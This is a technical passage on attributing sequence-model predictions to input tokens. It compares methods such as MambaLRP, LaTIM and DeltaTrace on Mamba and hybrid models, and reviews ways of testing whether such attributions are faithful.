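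To test the method, its developers removed the tokens of film reviews in order of credit and followed the logit of the predicted class. The score is the difference between the areas under two curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first. Higher is better, and a random order scores about 0:

| parameters of the Mamba model | 130 million | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
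|---|---|---|---|
| input times gradient | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| hidden attention with gradients | 1.19 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| *MambaLRP* | 1.98 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

On the smallest model, the score fell to 0.58 without the rule for the recurrence, but only to 1.72 without the rule for the gate and 1.94 without the rule for SiLU. So most of the gain comes from the recurrence rule, which gives tokens no credit for their effect on the coefficients. Arras and colleagues found a similar result for the gates of an LSTM.

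The method also shows how far back a Mamba model's predictions depend on the text. When the smallest model continued texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the method gave most of the credit to the last few tokens, but some to tokens throughout the text. For instance, when the model wrote 1972 as an album's release date, the method gave credit to earlier dates in the text.

### What LaTIM gains by removing a curve

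In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) follow each token's vector forward. Their method undoes the convolution's mixing, so it has to split SiLU of a sum into one part for each token. It applies SiLU to each token's part separately, which would turn 1.76 in the "hot dog" example into 1.46. This had the smallest error of the approximations they tried. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model, the average error was 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third.

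They also removed this SiLU from the model and trained it further. The error within each layer dropped to zero, and a standard score for translation quality fell only from 83.4 to 83.3. So, at least for this model and task, each layer can be split exactly with almost no loss in translation quality, though combining the layers is still a separate problem.

In one test, small Mamba models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so the researchers knew which earlier token each output should depend on. They measured how often a correct pair of tokens scored higher than an incorrect one. For the original Mamba, LaTIM reached 88%, hidden attention 84% and *MambaLRP* 40%, which is worse than guessing. *MambaLRP* did very well on film reviews, but the two tests measure different things. The copying test uses scores from the layer where the model learned to copy, whereas *MambaLRP* was designed to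 explain a final output.

A translation test supports the same conclusion. Pitorro and Treviso compared the credits with word pairs that people had matched between German and English sentences. A lower error rate means closer agreement. For the smallest original Mamba, LaTIM's error was 0.46 in its best layer, but 0.68 when it carried the credit through all the layers to the logits. *MambaLRP*, which also combines all the layers, had an error of 0.50. The 0.46 is somewhat optimistic because picking the best layer requires knowing the right answers. Human word pairs also measure whether credit is plausible rather than whether it is faithful. A model could choose an English word partly because of the English words before it, and a faithful method would then score worse.

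### Comparing two runs

A frozen coefficient can't show what a token did to that coefficient. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, get around this by running the model twice, once on the original text and once with the chosen tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. DeltaTrace then divides up the change in the log probability of a fixed response. Wherever the network multiplies two numbers $a$ and $b$, the change in the product splits as

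$$\Delta(ab) = \bar b\,\Delta a + \bar a\,\Delta b,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the runs and a bar is the average of the two. This is exact, and it gives credit to a gate whose value changes.

In the "river bank" example, the vector for "bank" was 4 and "river" lowered its input gate from 0.75 to 0.25. Suppose that in the reference run both vectors are 0 and the gate for "bank" is 0.75. The product of gate and vector is 1 in the original run and 0 in the reference run. The change in the vector gets 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the change in the gate gets 2 × (−0.5) = −1. If "river" caused the whole change in the gate, the credits are:

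| | "river" | "bank" | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gates held fixed | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| two runs | −2 | 2 | 0 |

"River" now gets credit for making "bank" count less. The numbers still depend on the reference. If we replaced only "river", it would get −3, the full effect of its removal.

For other functions, DeltaTrace divides the change in the output by the change in the input, which gives the slope of the line through both runs instead of the slope of the tangent at one of them. A Gated DeltaNet layer multiplies many changing factors in a row, so the method calculates the split twice, swapping the original and reference runs the second time, and averages the results. The tokens' credits add up to the measured change in log probability.

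Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, an earlier method from 2026, on the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B. On 48 questions that require combining several facts, the highest-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, included every supporting fact for 95.8% of the questions with DeltaTrace and 58.3% with FlashTrace. When the model had to find the values of two keys in a long text, DeltaTrace's top-ranked 10% of tokens contained 71.9% of the relevant ones, against 52.9% for FlashTrace. With eight keys, the figures were only 14.6% and 10.7%, while choosing tokens at random would give about 10%.

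DeltaTrace also did better on 9 of 13 tasks in a test that replaces the highest-ranked tokens and measures how quickly the response becomes less likely. The test replaces them with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, which may explain some of its advantage.

### A large contribution from the first token

Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, found a pattern that complicates any attempt to split a deep Mamba model's prediction among its past inputs. They treat depth as continuous time and study how the vector at each position changes from layer to layer. They prove that, for almost all starting points, the vectors at all later positions converge exponentially to the first token's vector or its negative as depth goes to infinity. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that decay rates and step sizes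 are the same for every entry of the vectors.

Falcon-Mamba-7B, a real model, shows a related pattern. Its hidden attention weights are spread fairly evenly over the text in the early layers, then concentrate on the first token as depth increases. In the last layers, the first token outweighs nearly everything else.

A split based on these weights could therefore give the first token much of the credit for a prediction late in a long text, but this would not show that the opening word matters so much. Mamba reads from left to right, so in every layer the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. If two texts begin with the same token, this vector is the same in both, and any difference between the token's contributions must come from the coefficients, which later tokens control, as with the space character in the ISAN. If a model starts every text with the same marker,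 the marker's contribution works much like an intercept that later tokens can make larger or smaller.

Convergence would also make the rest of the split less informative. If the vectors at most positions are nearly identical, the sum in a deep layer mostly adds up near-copies of one vector, and each position's share is a poor measure of what its token contributed.

### When a recurrent layer writes the question

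In hybrids, the recurrent layers can also affect the prediction in a way that direct credit doesn't measure. Zeng and colleagues gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They found that the recurrent layers determine what the softmax-attention layers look up. Previous work had attributed this kind of lookup mainly to the softmax-attention layers.

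In Qwen3.5-9B, the lookup first succeeds at one softmax-attention layer. The researchers replaced the output of the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it, at the last position of the prompt, with the output from a prompt that asked about a different key. The model then gave the other key's value in 99% of cases, although the dictionary and the question in the text had not changed. Copying only the memory of these three layers had the same effect.

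The three recurrent layers affect the lookup mostly by shaping the query. The softmax-attention layer's preference for the right entry, on a logarithmic scale, was normally 5.45. It fell to 1.36 when the researchers computed the query without the recurrent layers, but only to 4.80 when they computed the keys without them.

A split with frozen attention weights would credit "wood" in the dictionary, because that value reaches the output through the weighted average. It would give "mango" in the question no credit for selecting that entry, because "mango" does so by changing the weights. DeltaTrace also divides up the change in the weights, so it can credit "mango", but only if the question is among the tokens it replaces. If we mask only the dictionary, every word of the question gets exactly zero credit.

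Removing the layers can also fail to reveal their role. Without the three layers, the next softmax-attention layer's weight on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later softmax-attention layers found the answer. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less such redundancy, removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13%.

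## How can one test whether a contribution is right?

Suppose "dog" contributes 2 to the logit of "bark". We could interpret that number as a claim about the network's internal workings (how it arrived at the logit), its behavior (what the logit would be without "dog"), or the language itself (whether "dog" in a text is a sign that "bark" comes next).

An input's contribution can be a claim about the network's internal workings, its behavior, or the language itself. One number can be right about all three in a log-linear model whose context words are related to each other only through the next word. In most other cases the three answers differ, so each needs its own test. Testing a claim about internal workings requires a network we already understand. We can test a claim about behavior by changing the text and running the network again, and a claim about language by measuring how often words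 occur together in real text.

### Deleting and replacing words

Most published tests change the text. The usual one, deleting words in order of credit, checks only that order. Madsen and colleagues set a stricter condition, which they call agreement. The credits have to predict the change in the logit before anyone runs the network on the altered text:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi,$$

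where $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the predicted one and $\xi$ is the error we are willing to accept. Shilpika and colleagues use a similar measure, infidelity, in their comparison of methods on six language models. It is zero when the credits predict the effects perfectly.

Even a plain sum can fail this test if we delete the word instead of replacing its vector with zeros. In the impulse-response model, zeroing the vector for "dog" removes only that word's contribution, but deleting the word also moves every earlier word one step closer to the prediction. In an entry of the hidden state that keeps 0.9 of its value per step, the contributions of those earlier words all grow by 11%.

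Zeros simplify the arithmetic, but vectors of zeros rarely occur in a network's training. Madsen and colleagues therefore add a second condition, validity, which requires that the network was trained on the kind of change the test makes. Otherwise the result may only show how the network reacts to unfamiliar input. Many tests ignore this condition. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, replaces the vectors of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Deleting words instead leaves broken sentences. Replacing them with plausible alternatives keeps the text natural, but the result depends on which alternatives we choose.

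Deleting a word that mattered can also change the prediction very little, because something else, such as a second mention of the same fact, takes its place. The substitute can also come from outside the text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that supposedly supported a model's output and found a limited effect for every attribution method, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training.

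The scoring can also be biased. In some tests, a word's credit sets the probability that the word stays in the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average credits then keeps more of the text, and may score better for that reason alone. If two methods rank ten words identically, but their average credits are 0.6 and 0.3, the first keeps about six words and the second about three.

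### Tasks with a known answer

We can test contributions without damaging the text if we know in advance which inputs matter. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained 50 tiny LSTMs to add two numbers in a longer sequence and another 50 to subtract one from the other. On addition, four methods gave credits that matched the two numbers almost perfectly and gave the rest of the sequence almost nothing. These methods were input times gradient, replacing inputs with zeros, contextual decomposition, and passing credit backward while giving none to the gates. Fewer methods passed on subtraction, where the LSTM has to remember which number came first. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues warn that passing even the subtraction test doesn't show that a method suits a complex task.

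These LSTMs learned their solutions, so we still have to assume that they work as expected. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this assumption by setting the weights by hand. One network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Its memory rises by 0.46 for each "a" and falls by 0.46 for each "b", and the network applies a tanh at the end. Hao expects a good explanation to give all the letters credit of about the same size, positive for "a" and negative for "b".

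Replacing letters with zeros doesn't give that result. In "aaab", removing one "a" lowers the score by 0.30, while removing the "b" raises it by only 0.15, because the tanh flattens as the count rises. Both numbers correctly measure the effect of changing the input, but they are a poor description of how the network computes the score, since it counts every letter equally.

Another of Hao's tasks is to find patterns such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. In "aacb", every letter except the "c" is relevant. Hao built two networks that solve this task perfectly in different ways, and the methods still credited the "c" or missed an "a". Deletion has difficulty here because removing either "a" leaves the other to complete the pattern. All five methods that Hao tested gave wrong explanations on at least one task.

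### Mixed documents and subjects of verbs

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, found two ways to use ordinary text to build tests with known answers. For the first, they trained networks to recognize the topic of newsgroup posts, then mixed sentences from different posts into ten-sentence documents. If the network labels such a document "electronics", the word given the most credit should come from an electronics post.

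The second test uses Wikipedia sentences that stop just before a verb. The network predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural, and when it is right, the subject should get the most credit. These are the percentages of correct choices for LSTMs:

| method | mixed documents | subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| size of the gradient | 25 | 63 |
| input times gradient | 59 | 73 |
| deleting one word | 54 | 79 |
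| deleting seven words at a time | 77 | 66 |
| replacing one word with zeros | 60 | 86 |
| splitting the memory (Murdoch and Szlam) | 77 | 86 |
| passing credit backward, none to gates | 79 | 86 |
| linear model of short excerpts | 83 | 67 |
| random word | 22 | 27 |
| last word | – | 66 |

No method is best on both tests. Deleting seven words at a time works much better than deleting one when many words point to the same topic, but worse when a single noun determines the answer. The best method on mixed documents runs the network on thousands of excerpts of up to six words and fits a linear model to the results. It can't detect a link between words too far apart to fit in one excerpt, and on verbs it barely beats always choosing the last word.

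Murdoch and Szlam's memory split, which adds up exactly, does well on both. But Poerner and colleagues advise against it because it follows only the additive path through the network and gave inconsistent results on other architectures. In 36% of posts, the split chose a word that people had marked as relevant when it was applied to a quasi-recurrent network, compared with 72% for passing credit backward. This is probably because the network computes each update from several neighboring words, so the split can credit the wrong one.

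The known answers are only approximate. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb will be plural, but the test counts only "events" as correct. Human judgments can also miss words that a network uses. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a network probably learns it as a sign of electronics. One method credited the name, which was probably faithful but not plausible, since the person marking relevant words had not chosen it.

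### Does credit fade too soon?

The size of the gradient did worst on mixed documents. In recurrent networks, the gradient for an early input can also become very small, because it is a product with a factor for every later step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that in an LSTM each factor shrinks to roughly the forget gate times numbers no larger than 1. If the forget gate is always 0.9, at most 0.5% of the gradient is left after 50 steps.

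Low credit for early inputs isn't necessarily a mistake, since the forget gate also erases the information those inputs stored. To show that it is a mistake, we need a case where the network clearly uses them. Ismail and colleagues made 100-step sequences of random noise with a signal in one block of steps. When the block came first, the LSTM classified only 53.4% of the sequences correctly. It had hardly learned to use the block, so low credit for it was reasonable. When the block ran from step 30 to step 70, accuracy was 98.6%, but the score for overlap between the credit and the block was still 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score also falls when the credits are small everywhere, so we can't tell from a zero where the credit went.

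Their experiment with brain scans is more convincing. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize from recordings which task a person was doing. The recordings also included a rest period with no useful information, yet more than 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from that period. Removing that top tenth reduced its accuracy by 2%. They also trained a modified LSTM that has direct access to earlier inputs. Removing the inputs ranked highest for the modified LSTM reduced the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%. So the ordinary LSTM depended more on those inputs than on the ones its own gradients ranked highest.

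### Recent comparisons on language models

Recent tests on large language models still rely mainly on changing the input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces credit from an answer back to the prompt through the text the model wrote in between. This method beat crediting the prompt directly in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, on two sets of questions with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. These results are good evidence that it ranks parts of the prompt better, but they don't establish that the sizes of the credits are right.

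A high score can also measure a different kind of credit. The method in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. But it ranks components inside a transformer, such as attention heads, by how much the model depends on them for a task. It doesn't divide a prediction among the words of the text, so its score doesn't show whether per-word credit is right.

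Arora and colleagues point out that a random order of components scores about 0.25 on the benchmark, because performance is restored once the test includes all of them. The same concern applies to word rankings, so a score needs to be compared with that of a random ranking. In a second version of the mixed-document test, which used restaurant reviews labeled positive or negative, picking a random word was right 70% of the time, while picking by gradient size was right only 67% of the time.

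### Words that cancel other words

A contribution can pass every deletion test and still mislead us about language. Suppose one instrument records a signal plus noise, and a second records only the noise. The best estimate of the signal is the first reading minus the second. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 5, the readings are 7 and 5, and their contributions are 7 and −5. The second reading's contribution is large, although the reading by itself contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues described the problem in 2014 for models that interpret brain recordings.

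Words can do the same. Imagine four equally common kinds of text, in which "bark" comes next whenever the text mentions an animal:

| the text mentions | count of "dog" | count of "hot" | "dog" minus "hot" | is "bark" next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| a dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| a hot dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |

"Bark" comes next in half the texts with "hot" and half the texts without it, so "hot" by itself doesn't help predict "bark". The best additive model still subtracts the count of "hot" from the count of "dog", because some occurrences of "dog" refer to food. If the logit of "bark" is 8 times this difference minus 4, one "hot" contributes −8. Setting its count to zero raises the logit by exactly 8, so the contribution is right about both the computation and the behavior. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the −8 that texts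 with "hot" rarely continue with "bark".

To find out how a word is related to the next one, we have to look at many texts. Here, the model's output has zero covariance with the count of "hot" and positive covariance with the count of "dog". Foerster and colleagues did this kind of check by comparing their network's contributions with letter-pair frequencies.

Measuring information instead of use creates the opposite problem. If two words usually occur together and the model uses only one, the other is still informative about the output. One version of the Shapley value fills in missing inputs according to what usually accompanies the known ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier results showing that this version can give large credit to inputs that are irrelevant to the model.

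When two words always occur together, the training text can't determine how a model should divide the credit between them. If "San" and "Francisco" never appear apart, weights of 3 and 0 give the same predictions as 0 and 3, or 5 and −2. These models would differ only on a text that has one word without the other, which would be unlike anything in training. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that per-input credit can fail for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving credit to groups instead.

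### Can people predict the model from its contributions?

A contribution may be correct and still be of little use if people can't work out what it implies. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested this with the simplest case, logistic regression with two inputs and two classes. They illustrate the difficulty with a weight of 1.61, which multiplies the odds by 5 when the input rises by 1. The same rise in the input increases a risk from 10% to 36%, but from 25% to about 63%.

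The participants were 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the authors' firm. They saw a model's weights, an input and the resulting probability, then predicted how the probability would change when one input changed. They did the same for a version of the model that replaces the S-shaped curve from logits to probabilities with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1. In that version, the weight of 1.61 becomes 31 percentage points, whatever the starting risk.

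People predicted the direction of the change almost as well with the logistic model as with the straight-line version. The gap was between 3 and 16 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For the size of the change, the gap was between 23 and 50 points. When asked about size with the logistic model, people most often answered "don't know", and only a few answers were correct.

Dervovic and colleagues didn't tell the participants what kind of model they were looking at, although three practice rounds showed how each one behaved. Someone with the formula and a calculator could get every answer right. So the study shows that skilled people can't easily read the size of an effect from the weights, though explanations often present weights for that purpose.

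Contributions are even harder to test in next-token prediction. The sign of a weight always gives the direction of the change when there are two classes, but it may not with a softmax over many candidates. For example, "dog" added 0.5 to the logit of "run" but made "run" less likely.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether one can tell from an input's credit how a model responds when that input changes a little. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the model's output minus the average output over some reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's credit depends only on that input's function. The Shapley value and integrated gradients usually satisfy both conditions.

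The proof assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside the small range we are asking about. It also assumes that the model class includes models that behave a given way inside that range and follow almost any piecewise linear function outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

An example with a single input shows why these methods fail. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0. One model's output is −1 at the reference and 1 at the input, where it is rising. A second model has the same two outputs, but its output peaks between the two points and is falling at the input. Completeness gives the input a credit of 1 − (−1) = 2 in both models, so we can't tell from the credit whether a small increase in the input would raise the output, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

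The theorem extends this to any two kinds of local behavior. Suppose a rule uses the credit to decide whether a model is rising or falling. If the rule is right at least 80% of the time for every rising model, there are falling models for which it is right at most 20% of the time. A rule that ignored the credit and guessed "rising" at random 80% of the time would do as well.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods could work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. The Shapley value and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

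The theorem doesn't apply when the model class contains only linear models, because a straight line can't change direction between the reference and the input. It can still apply when every model is a sum of separate functions of each input, because those functions can bend. The models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct in the proof are sums of this kind, with one bent curve for each input and no interactions between inputs.

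A log-linear model of which words are present is safe for a different reason. The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it could be extended to inputs with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, and a straight line fits any two points. If absence is the reference, the word's credit is exactly the effect of removing it. But we can't tell from the credit for "dog" what "cat" would have contributed if it had replaced "dog".

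The ISAN's split is also outside the theorem, but for a reason that is hardly reassuring. The theorem covers methods whose credit depends only on the function a model computes, the input and the reference inputs. An ISAN's contributions also depend on the zero point of its hidden state, which is arbitrary.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. In their example, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%. Removing one word from a text to see its effect takes only one extra run, but the result depends on how we remove the word.
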